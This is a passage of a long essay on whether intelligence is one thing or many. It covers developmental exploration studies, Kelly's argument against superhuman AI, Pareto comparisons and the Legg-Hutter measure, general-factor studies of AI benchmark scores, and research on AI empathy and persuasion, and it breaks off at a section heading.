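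A larger study casts doubt on the idea that people trade exploration for exploitation as they grow up. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) analysed 281 people aged 5 to 55 who searched for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles. Participants had 25 choices, and neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards. The youngest children tried more different tiles, but this didn't lead them to better ones. Older participants explored less and found higher rewards. Giron and colleagues conclude that development improves both exploration and exploitation. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* also describes an unsettled debate in which some researchers find that older children explore more broadly and younger ones tend to repeat themselves.

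Success in the tasks depends on different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Searching the grid well requires generalising from the tiles already seen, which adults are good at, but with the striped blocks the mistake was to generalise too soon. The word "trade-off" is also ambiguous. Exploring and exploiting exclude each other as actions, since you can't eat at both restaurants tonight, but they needn't exclude each other as abilities, because a person can get better at both and at judging when to switch.

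A realist might add that the restaurant problem has a single goal, eating as well as possible over the whole stay, and that a sufficiently intelligent diner would work out the best plan. Gopnik answers that the calculation is intractable in realistically complex environments, so any actual mind has to rely on shortcuts, and the shortcuts that suit a child's situation don't suit an adult's. This seems right, and it's a better argument for several intelligences than the ant example. It is also compatible with the general factor, because the positive manifold concerns differences between people, usually of similar age, while Gopnik is comparing stages of the same life.

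### Care and empowerment

The third intelligence has much less behind it. When Gopnik gave an earlier version of the talk, NYU's *Three Ages and Three Intelligences* (2023), the third term was "care". By 2025 it was "empower", which has a technical meaning in AI research. An agent has more empowerment the more its actions determine what happens next and the more different outcomes it can bring about. In symbols, it is the largest possible value of

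$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

where $A$ is the action and $O$ the outcome. $H(O)$ measures how varied the outcomes are, and $H(O \mid A)$ how unpredictable they remain once one knows the action. A light switch with two reliable settings gives 1 bit of empowerment. A dial with eight reliable levels of brightness gives 3 bits. If turning the dial produced a random brightness every time, it would give none, however varied the results.

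In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, tested whether people look for this combination of control and variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 young adults three machines. One always made stars of the same size, one made stars of random sizes, and one made a larger or smaller star depending on the slot. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46 percent of the children and 81 percent of the adults chose the right slot on the machine that offered both control and variety, compared with the third expected by chance. When asked which machine they would keep to play with, most adults chose that one again, but the children showed no clear preference.

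This study included no elderly people, so it can't show that empowerment is characteristic of old age. If anything, it shows that young adults already look for it. The study also concerns control over one's *own* surroundings, whereas the announcement of another of Gopnik's talks, Wonderfest's *Three Intelligences*, describes the third intelligence as empowering others through care and teaching. A person could be very good at one and bad at the other, like a tyrant, who has a great deal of empowerment in the technical sense but does little to empower others.

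Gopnik relies on anthropology and biology for her account of the role of old people. She says in the Mindscape interview that grandparents are more likely than parents to pass on songs and stories, and that orca grandmothers lead their pods to food when it is scarce. She also describes, quite convincingly, the judgement that caring for someone takes, since a good parent or teacher has to help another person become independent without letting them come to serious harm. But she presents this as work in progress. It is a plausible reason to take caregiving seriously as a skill, but not yet evidence of a separate intelligence specific to one stage of life.

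### If every adaptation is intelligent

Oldenburg and colleagues themselves raise an objection that is hard for strict pluralists to answer. If intelligence means any cognitive strategy that helps a creature adapt to its environment, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They call such a concept "analytically vacuous".

Hoffmann faces this problem because he accepts that the ability to adapt is crucial to intelligence. He notes that some species have existed much longer than humans, who seem prone to destroying themselves. Horseshoe crabs would score highly on that measure, since their ancestors looked much the same long before there were people. (Definitions that count self-replication as intelligence invite the same objection.) Restricting the definition to *cognitive* strategies helps only if one can say what makes a strategy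 cognitive, which is most of what people wanted from a definition of intelligence.

Oldenburg and colleagues respond by turning to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. They call these properties relational, meaning that they hold only for a particular set of species. This is sensible, but strict pluralism was meant to explain what intelligence is, and they end up recommending that researchers talk about something else. Their approach also brings back comparison, since someone who won't say that a machine is more intelligent than people may still have to say that it is more dangerous to them.

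A moderate pluralist can do better with a short list of capacities, provided that a creature can lack them and that researchers can measure them without first checking which creatures survived. Exploration and exploitation meet both conditions. A newly hatched chick pecks competently but learns little, a two-year-old experiments constantly but can't look after himself, and the adults with the striped blocks stopped exploring too soon. Care meets the first condition, since octopuses leave their young to fend for themselves, but Gopnik's experiments do not yet measure how well anyone cares for others. There is also no obvious reason to stop at three capacities. As with Gardner's list, the choice depends partly on the list's purpose, so it is somewhat arbitrary but still meaningful.

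In return, the moderate version has to allow comparisons between humans and machines, one capacity at a time. Gopnik's trade-offs don't prevent a machine from surpassing humans in several capacities. A trade-off limits what a mind can do with a fixed amount of time and computing power, so a mind with more of these resources could do better at both of the competing tasks. Gopnik points out that some bees scout while others work, so the colony explores and exploits at once. A company with enough computers could divide these tasks among copies of a single program in the same way.

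## Whether a machine can be smarter than people if there is no single scale

A moderate pluralist can compare a machine with people one capacity at a time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks such comparisons never add up to an overall verdict, so calling a machine "smarter than humans" means nothing. He is right that there is no neutral way to combine them. But one mind can come out ahead of another however the comparisons are combined, and then "smarter" has a clear meaning.

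### Kelly's argument

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius further up and a superintelligence far above both. Nobody has a measurement that would rank a squirrel, a gorilla, an octopus and a parrot by intelligence. Zoologists measure many kinds of thinking, and an animal can do well on one and badly on another. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it does badly at other kinds of thinking. Kelly sees machines the same way, since a calculator excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

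Kelly also argues from engineering that every mind faces the same compromise as a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well: "You cannot optimize every dimension." Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, some machines can outrun a person and others can outlift one, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do. He expects AI to develop in the same way, into hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

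These two arguments don't fit together very well. The first is about whether "smarter than humans" means anything, and the second is a forecast that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do. But in making the forecast, Kelly describes quite precisely what a machine smarter than humans would be like, which he couldn't do if the phrase were meaningless.

The forecast is open to doubt. Like Gopnik's trade-offs, Kelly's compromise becomes less strict when a system has more computing power. A system can also contain specialized parts. A program that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, as people do, and Kelly himself expects engineers to combine many modes of thinking into complex "societies of mind".

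Kelly ends his essay more cautiously than its title suggests. He says he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero. He agrees that engineers should try to build friendly AI with values that match ours. He objects only to letting such an unlikely danger guide science and policy, which he compares to letting the possibility of an asteroid strike govern city planning.

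### Better at every component

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, takes no side on whether intelligence has many dimensions. The author argues that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful either way. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the author at each of these skills, so nobody needs a formula for combining them to say who is the better player.

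Economists have a name for this relation, Pareto superiority. Mind A is Pareto superior to mind B if A is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. In symbols, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ for their scores on ability $i$,

$$a_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every } i, \qquad a_j > b_j \ \text{for at least one } j$$

The definition requires no common unit. One can say that one person runs faster and throws further than another without deciding how many metres of throwing equal one second of running.

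An example with invented scores shows when the weights matter. Mind A scores 9, 9 and 4 on three abilities, and mind B scores 5, 5 and 8. The table gives their weighted averages as the third ability gets more of the weight and the other two share the rest. The last column gives A's average after its third score rises from 4 to 8.5.

| Weight on the third ability | A (9, 9, 4) | B (5, 5, 8) | Improved A (9, 9, 8.5) |
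|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 33% | 7.3 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.75 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.65 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Before the improvement, B ranks above A only if the third ability gets more than 50 percent of the weight. Someone who gives it 70 percent will call B smarter, someone who gives it one third will call A smarter, and neither has made a mistake. Kelly has this situation in mind. After the improvement, A leads on all three abilities, so it ranks first under every weighting and under any other formula that always rewards a higher score.

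Even the original A and B can be compared. Anyone who gives the third ability less than half the weight will rank A higher, and people who agree on that much can agree on the ranking without settling the exact weights. So we can sometimes compare minds without giving each one a precise score.

A reader who commented on the Princeton post objected that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody knows the components of intelligence as well. If a list of those components is incomplete, a machine that beats people at everything on it might still lag at whatever is missing. This is a reason to be cautious about announcing that a machine has overtaken us. It doesn't show that the announcement would be meaningless, since a doubter can name the missing ability and someone can test it.

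Princeton CITP also concludes that if machine intelligence stays many-sided, machines will pass people on one ability after another rather than all at once. For quite a while, each will be better than the other at some things.

### How rare a clean sweep is

A mind with a lead on every ability would be a rare find if abilities were independent of one another. Take two minds at random and compare them on $k$ abilities, with no ties. The first has a chance of one half of winning each comparison, so it wins all of them with probability $(1/2)^k$. The second has the same chance, which makes the probability that either of them sweeps the board

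$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}$$

If abilities are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds is better at all of them is one half for two abilities, one quarter for three and 1 in 512 for ten. Someone who believes in a long list of independent intelligences should therefore expect almost any two minds to each be better than the other at some things.

One mind is more likely to beat another on every ability if the abilities are correlated. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the probability for $k$ abilities is exactly $2/(k+1)$. This is because the $k$ comparisons behave like comparisons of $k$ random numbers with one further random number, and one mind wins them all if that further number is the highest or lowest of all $k+1$. For ten abilities the probability is 2 in 11, or about 18 percent, which is more than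 ninety times the figure for independent abilities. With a perfect correlation, one mind always wins on every ability, so a single scale is enough to rank the two.

So the positive manifold makes clear winners more common when we compare minds. But the calculation applies only to pairs drawn from one population, which a machine and a person are not. The company that builds the machine can look for the abilities on which the machine lags and improve those.

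### A single score for all possible tasks

Legg and Hutter tried to leave nothing off the list. Their measure of universal intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's success in every environment, and they fix the weights with a rule:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

As before, $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, but $V_\mu^\pi$ is now the total reward the agent can expect there. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The new term, $K(\mu)$, is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 1/1,024 for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and about one in a million for one that takes 20.

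Legg and Hutter justify this rule with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that tends to try simple explanations first will do well in simple environments, which receive most of the weight.

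The measure gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have succeeded, and usually repeats the most successful one, would score higher. Most people would agree that Deep Blue is narrow, even if they wouldn't call the crude program clever.

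A program's length, however, depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed extra program, so changing the computer lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits, and for reasonable computers that number is small. But even a modest change in length can change the weight greatly, since a ten-bit difference multiplies or divides it by 1,024.

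Eight years later, Hutter himself helped to show how badly the choice of reference computer can distort the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings none. They then choose a reference computer that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Any agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards.

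Leike and Hutter apply the same method to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference computer. If the measure uses a different one, AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some choice of reference computer. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

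They built these examples to be perverse, and they call the reference computers in some of them "unnatural". No sensible person would use these examples to rank anybody. But mathematicians have not found a criterion that separates natural computers from unnatural ones. One attempt failed, and requiring the computer to be easy to simulate on some standard machine only means that somebody has to choose the standard machine. So the mathematics doesn't determine the weights, and somebody has to judge which tasks matter.

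The same paper contains a less well-known result that limits the baseball reply. If one counts every environment that a computer could simulate, no agent is Pareto superior to any other. Even when one agent seems better than another throughout, the two must act differently at some point. An environment could, from that point on, give full reward to any agent that does what the weaker one does, and nothing to any other. The weaker agent wins there, just as an amateur baseball player would beat a professional at a game that rewarded dropping the ball. One can construct such an environment for any agent.

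Pareto superiority is therefore useful only for a limited list of abilities that someone has reason to care about. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already has such a limit, because it speaks of "virtually all domains of interest". It asks for a little less than a clean sweep, since "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and for more in another respect, since the machine has to be far ahead and not just slightly. What counts as a domain of interest is up to people, but they don't disagree about it very much. Hardly anyone would leave out science, engineering, planning and persuasion. (Whether a machine would have to lead in all of them to be dangerous is a separate matter.)

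### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel arrive at a similar view of the weights without the mathematics. They ask the reader to imagine sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting the types, and calculating that a certain system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. "Always" is too strong, because if one system is better than another at nearly every type of task, the two models will agree about which ranks higher, even if their numbers differ widely. Their point does hold when neither system has such a broad advantage.

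Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue mainly against what they call the linear model of AI progress, in which AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then advances to superintelligence. They distinguish *familiar* intelligence, which resembles ours, from *strange* intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would ever make. They expect AI to stay strange because it is built differently from a brain and has a different history.

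Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of programs that label photographs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the program then mislabels it badly. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments in which the programs responded quite consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. One ridiculous error therefore doesn't show that a system is stupid. For the same reason, they give little weight to a machine's high IQ score.

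Pluralism can also give people a reason to worry more about AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may wait for AI to behave just like us before they conclude that superintelligence is near. AI may never behave that way. A system could become enormously capable while still failing at things that any child can do, and people who judged it by those failures would overlook how capable it was. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a broad concept of intelligence is useful for AI safety, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson that Kelly draws from the same premise.

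Their case is weaker where it relies on human psychology. They cite Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, which the positive manifold contradicts. But they conclude only that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information *to the extent that* the correlations are weak. Researchers can use test scores to measure how weak they are, in machines as well as in people.

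### The claim that machines are already there

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took a very different view in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but there are clear cases on either side, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. We judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four think we should judge machines the same way.

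This only partly contradicts Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Chen and his colleagues claim that machines have crossed a vague line, and a system can cross such a line without being smarter than people or having a definite position on a scale. Both groups also agree that odd mistakes prove little. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel, unlike Chen and his colleagues, deny that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks.

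Several philosophers objected in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the *Nature* piece defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuses critics of favouring humans when they point out that some human tasks require a body. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't settle the matter, because a table listing a good answer to every possible question could in principle pass any written test without being intelligent. Kenny Easwaran pointed to a sentence where the four set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans.

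Maudlin's objection is about whether a machine deserves to be called "intelligent". It has little bearing on which tasks the machine can perform, since the table's answers would be just as good as anyone else's. Easwaran's point matters more for pluralism, because the four set aside the view that strict pluralists hold. Their article can't refute pluralism because it assumes that pluralism is false.

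### What the test scores of AI models have in common

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models as psychologists do in people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test, and calculate how scores on different benchmarks correlate.

The newest such study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used complete results for 96 versions of AI models on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long texts, following instructions, and tasks that imitate paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. Psychologists usually quote 40 to 50 percent for *g* in people.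 The methods differ, so the two figures aren't closely comparable, but the machines' scores clearly correlate at least as strongly as people's do.

If these abilities followed bell curves with that correlation, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all twelve benchmarks roughly 40 percent of the time. If the abilities were independent, this would happen once in 2,048 comparisons. Pareto superiority should therefore be common among AI models. The correlations also count against a simple version of Kelly's compromise. If strength in one area required weakness in others, the models that are best at programming should be mediocre at science questions, and on the whole they are not.

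Earlier studies mostly agree that there is a general factor but disagree about which other factors accompany it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots.) Zhu summarises three older papers. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced models' scores to a few main components and used them to predict performance on other tasks. The same year, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests taken by 591 models. Burnell and colleagues, who studied 29 models and 27 tasks in 2023, needed three factors. Another group has since reported eight. Zhu points out that the number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors.

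Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from another leaderboard in *AI Cartography*. A structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers the researchers had held back. They also found exceptions to the rule that everything improves together, as larger models' progress on one benchmark can come with worse results on another. Kelly's compromises seem to occur, but they are not strong enough to hide the general trend.

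Zhu's results also suggest that a single number accounts for most, but not all, of the differences between models. The usual statistical rule finds only one factor in the data. But when Zhu left out one of the benchmarks for professional work and predicted it from the rest, a single overall index explained 77 percent of the differences between models, while three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors lost this advantage with some prediction methods, though those methods also fitted the data less well.

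### Why a common factor is weaker evidence than it looks

The general factor in AI scores may arise because collections of AI models mix old with new and small with large, and the newer and larger models generally do better on all the tests. If a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, the three scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all of them, but nobody would conclude that one ability underlies both arithmetic and jumping.

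Two of the studies tried to measure how much of the general factor reflects newer and larger models. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the share of the tests' common variation that the factor explains fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although with only 96 versions the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about twice that. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted the scores for size. So a good part of the factor reflects companies building bigger and newer models, but neither date nor size explains a substantial part of it.

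Many of the models on a leaderboard are slightly altered copies of the same few originals, so the models are not independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes the results look more precise than they are.

None of this makes the general factor an illusion. A pluralist who accepts mutualism or process overlap theory says that *g* in people summarises the joint effect of several causes, and the same can be said of machines. Greater size, more data and better training are separate causes, and a model that has all three tends to improve on tasks of all kinds. It is then fair to call it smarter than last year's model, even if there is no single substance that it has more of.

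The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a summary of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI, uses the index and lists some of its limits. The index compares models only with one another and doesn't measure how capable any of them is in absolute terms. Epoch itself notes that a specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field. The audit also repeated its analysis with two other scales. Two of its three findings pointed in the same direction on both, and the third held up on only one. The choice of index doesn't matter much for broad trends, but it can affect finer conclusions.

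### Ahead of people and behind them

Abilities can correlate strongly among models even if the models are better than people at some of them and much worse at others. In an invented example, three models score 60, 75 and 90 on algebra and 10, 20 and 30 on picture puzzles, while the average person scores 50 and 80. The two abilities correlate perfectly among the models, and the third model is better than the other two at both. Yet all three models are better than the average person at algebra and much worse at the puzzles. Whether the best model or the average person is smarter depends on how much weight each ability is given.

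Real results have looked much like this. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches several boxes by elimination for a hidden token, then for the next one, without going back to boxes that can't contain it. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves, and people given the same record scored 0.98 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when the pictures came with a written description that added no new information. People without the record found it hard to remember where they had already searched, while models often failed to use the record they had.

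In a test of abstract patterns, whether people or machines did better even depended on how the patterns were presented. People got about 81 percent right when the patterns were pictures and about 44 percent when they were strings of symbols, whereas the models did better with the symbols. GPT-5 outscored the human volunteers on the symbolic puzzles, getting 54 to 60 percent right depending on the format of the answer. There were only nine volunteers for each format. Haznitrama and colleagues also tested models from 2025, so newer ones may well have closed these gaps. The results do show that such gaps can exist in models that do very well elsewhere.

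The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from arithmetic. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, five of which are a bit small. The answer is 190, since the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on word problems with irrelevant details like this one. The essay concludes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. Taken literally, this conflicts with the correlations that Zhu and others found. But both can be true, because a model with high marks in one subject can be likely to have high marks in another and still get a question wrong when someone rewords it, or fail at easy things that a person with the same marks could usually do.

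That is also why machines' results on human tests are hard to interpret. The Yale Review points out that a bar exam assumes the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. A person who passes it can almost certainly also follow a conversation and notice an irrelevant detail, so examiners don't check for these abilities, but they would have to with a machine.

Kelly's claim therefore holds for mixed cases, in which a machine leads on some abilities that matter and lags on others. At least some recent models have been like this. The question of whether such a machine is smarter than people has no answer that everyone must accept. But each gap that developers close brings the machine nearer to the position of the improved A in the table, which ranks first under any weighting. Pluralism does not rule out a machine reaching that position.

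The benchmarks can't show how close machines are to that position, because they cover only what someone has chosen to test. None of Zhu's twelve covers comforting a friend or bringing up a child. A general factor in those scores doesn't guarantee that a model that leads on all twelve would also be good at these.

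## Empathy and social skill as forms of intelligence

Many people who doubt that a machine could be smarter than they are have comforting a friend or bringing up a child in mind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Empathy and social understanding are forms of intelligence.
2. Machines lack them.
3. A mind that lacks a form of intelligence is not superior to a mind that has it.
4. So machines are not superior to people.

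Step 3 is reasonable, since anyone who gives empathy enough weight can rank people first. But "empathy" can mean at least three things, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes steps 1 and 2 both true.

### Three things called empathy

Suppose a nurse meets a man who is waiting for test results. She can tell from his questions that he is frightened, and of what. Working out what another person thinks or feels is called cognitive empathy. Her own stomach tightens, which is affective empathy, or feeling something in response to another person's feeling. She also wants him to be all right, so she sits with him after her shift ends. Psychologists call this compassion, or concern for others.

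The three often occur together, but they don't have to. A good interrogator knows what a prisoner fears without sharing the fear. A baby who cries because another baby is crying feels something without understanding much. Someone may send money every month to people whose feelings she has never tried to imagine.

Cognitive empathy is an ability. Some judgments about what others think and feel are better than others, people differ in how often they make the better ones, and tests of emotional understanding correlate with tests of reasoning. Step 1 is therefore plausible, and researchers can test step 2. For affective empathy, step 2 is plausible but hard to prove, and step 1 is doubtful because a feeling isn't obviously a way of solving problems. Concern for others is even less like an ability. It is a motive, so it affects what people try to do more than how well they do it. Gardner used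 the word "intelligence" broadly but refused to extend it to morality.

### Winning people over

The newest and largest body of evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI model, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the AI models shifted it.

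| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no good evidence that any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

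The researchers attributed the AI models' lead over the coached debaters to longer, faster replies rather than a better ability to read people. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the models sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the lead disappeared. The models then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

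So an AI model can change people's minds without feeling anything for them, and perhaps without understanding them unusually well. (Even at human speed the models drew level with the coached debaters, which is hardly a sign of social incompetence.)

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a professional fundraiser. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the model as more empathetic.

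These effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. The conversations were also typed and between strangers, so a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive in person.

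### Sounding compassionate

Other researchers have studied how compassionate AI replies seem, rather than whether there is any compassion behind them. In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found that people given the choice tend to choose empathy from a human, even though they rate the AI's empathy higher.

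An earlier set of experiments shows how much it matters whether people know who wrote a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In the largest experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 points among raters who didn't know who had written each reply, and less than half that, 0.38, among raters who did.

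In the final experiment, every reply carried a correct label, and the raters also judged how understanding, validating and caring it was. The AI scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring, 3.24 against 2.69. Caring is arguably the quality a text generator has the weakest claim to, so these ratings measure how well a reply expresses concern but can't show that the concern exists.

The comparison was also a little unfair to the volunteers. There were only five of them, and they were trained for telephone calls, not writing. The raters were also bystanders, not the people being comforted. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people received the replies themselves. The recipients felt more heard when they believed a human had written to them. When the replies were correctly labelled, they felt equally heard by the AI and the humans, apparently because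 the AI's better wording offset their preference for a human writer.

Sceptics think the label matters because sympathy is worth having only if you believe that someone means it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to one such sceptic, objects that a parent's empathy has value even if the child takes it for an act. That seems right, but it doesn't obviously show that an AI model's empathy has value too. The parent's empathy has value whatever the child believes partly because it gets the parent out of bed when the child is ill. None of these experiments tested whether an AI model would do anything comparable.

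### Knowing what people feel and believe

Tests of emotional intelligence measure cognitive empathy more directly, because they have answers that count as correct. A typical question describes Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, and asks whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six AI models, ten times each. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people, many of them students, on whom psychologists had first tried out the tests.

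One of the five tests covers how you would handle your own feelings. In one example, you have finished an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. The possible responses include thinking about the client's praise and deciding that your boss is always unfair. The models scored 86 percent on this test and the human group 56 percent. As far as anyone knows, the models don't get irritated with a boss, so good answers evidently don't require the feelings that the questions are about.

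These scores may overstate the models' ability. The correct answers to several of the tests come from psychologists' theories of emotion, which gives an advantage to a model trained on psychology textbooks. Some of the questions are also available online, so the models may have seen them before. To check for more than memory, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The new versions were about as difficult overall as the originals, and scores on the two correlated at 0.46. Other participants judged that 88 percent of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the originals. The model probably needed some usable knowledge of how emotions work to write such questions.

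Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. Researchers test the understanding of beliefs with short stories. In one, a girl puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. To say correctly that she will look for it in the drawer, you have to keep what she believes apart from what is true. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which language models were at least as good at theory of mind as many people.

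Neither a person nor a model needs to feel anything to answer correctly. Answering may not take a deep understanding of other minds either, because these stories are famous and the models will have been trained on many of them. A model can also get the usual version right and then fail when someone rewords it, as models did when arithmetic problems included irrelevant details. But a model that sometimes misjudges a belief still has some cognitive empathy, just as a person does.

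Step 2 is therefore out of date for cognitive empathy, at least in writing. One can still say that machines lack affective empathy and so are not superior to us. This may be enough for people who mainly mind losing what makes humans special. People who fear for their jobs can take some comfort from Wenger and colleagues' results, since clients who prefer a human being may keep paying for one. But a lack of feeling hasn't stopped machines from predicting and influencing people, so it doesn't protect us from losing control of them.

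### Why a broader definition can make the fear worse

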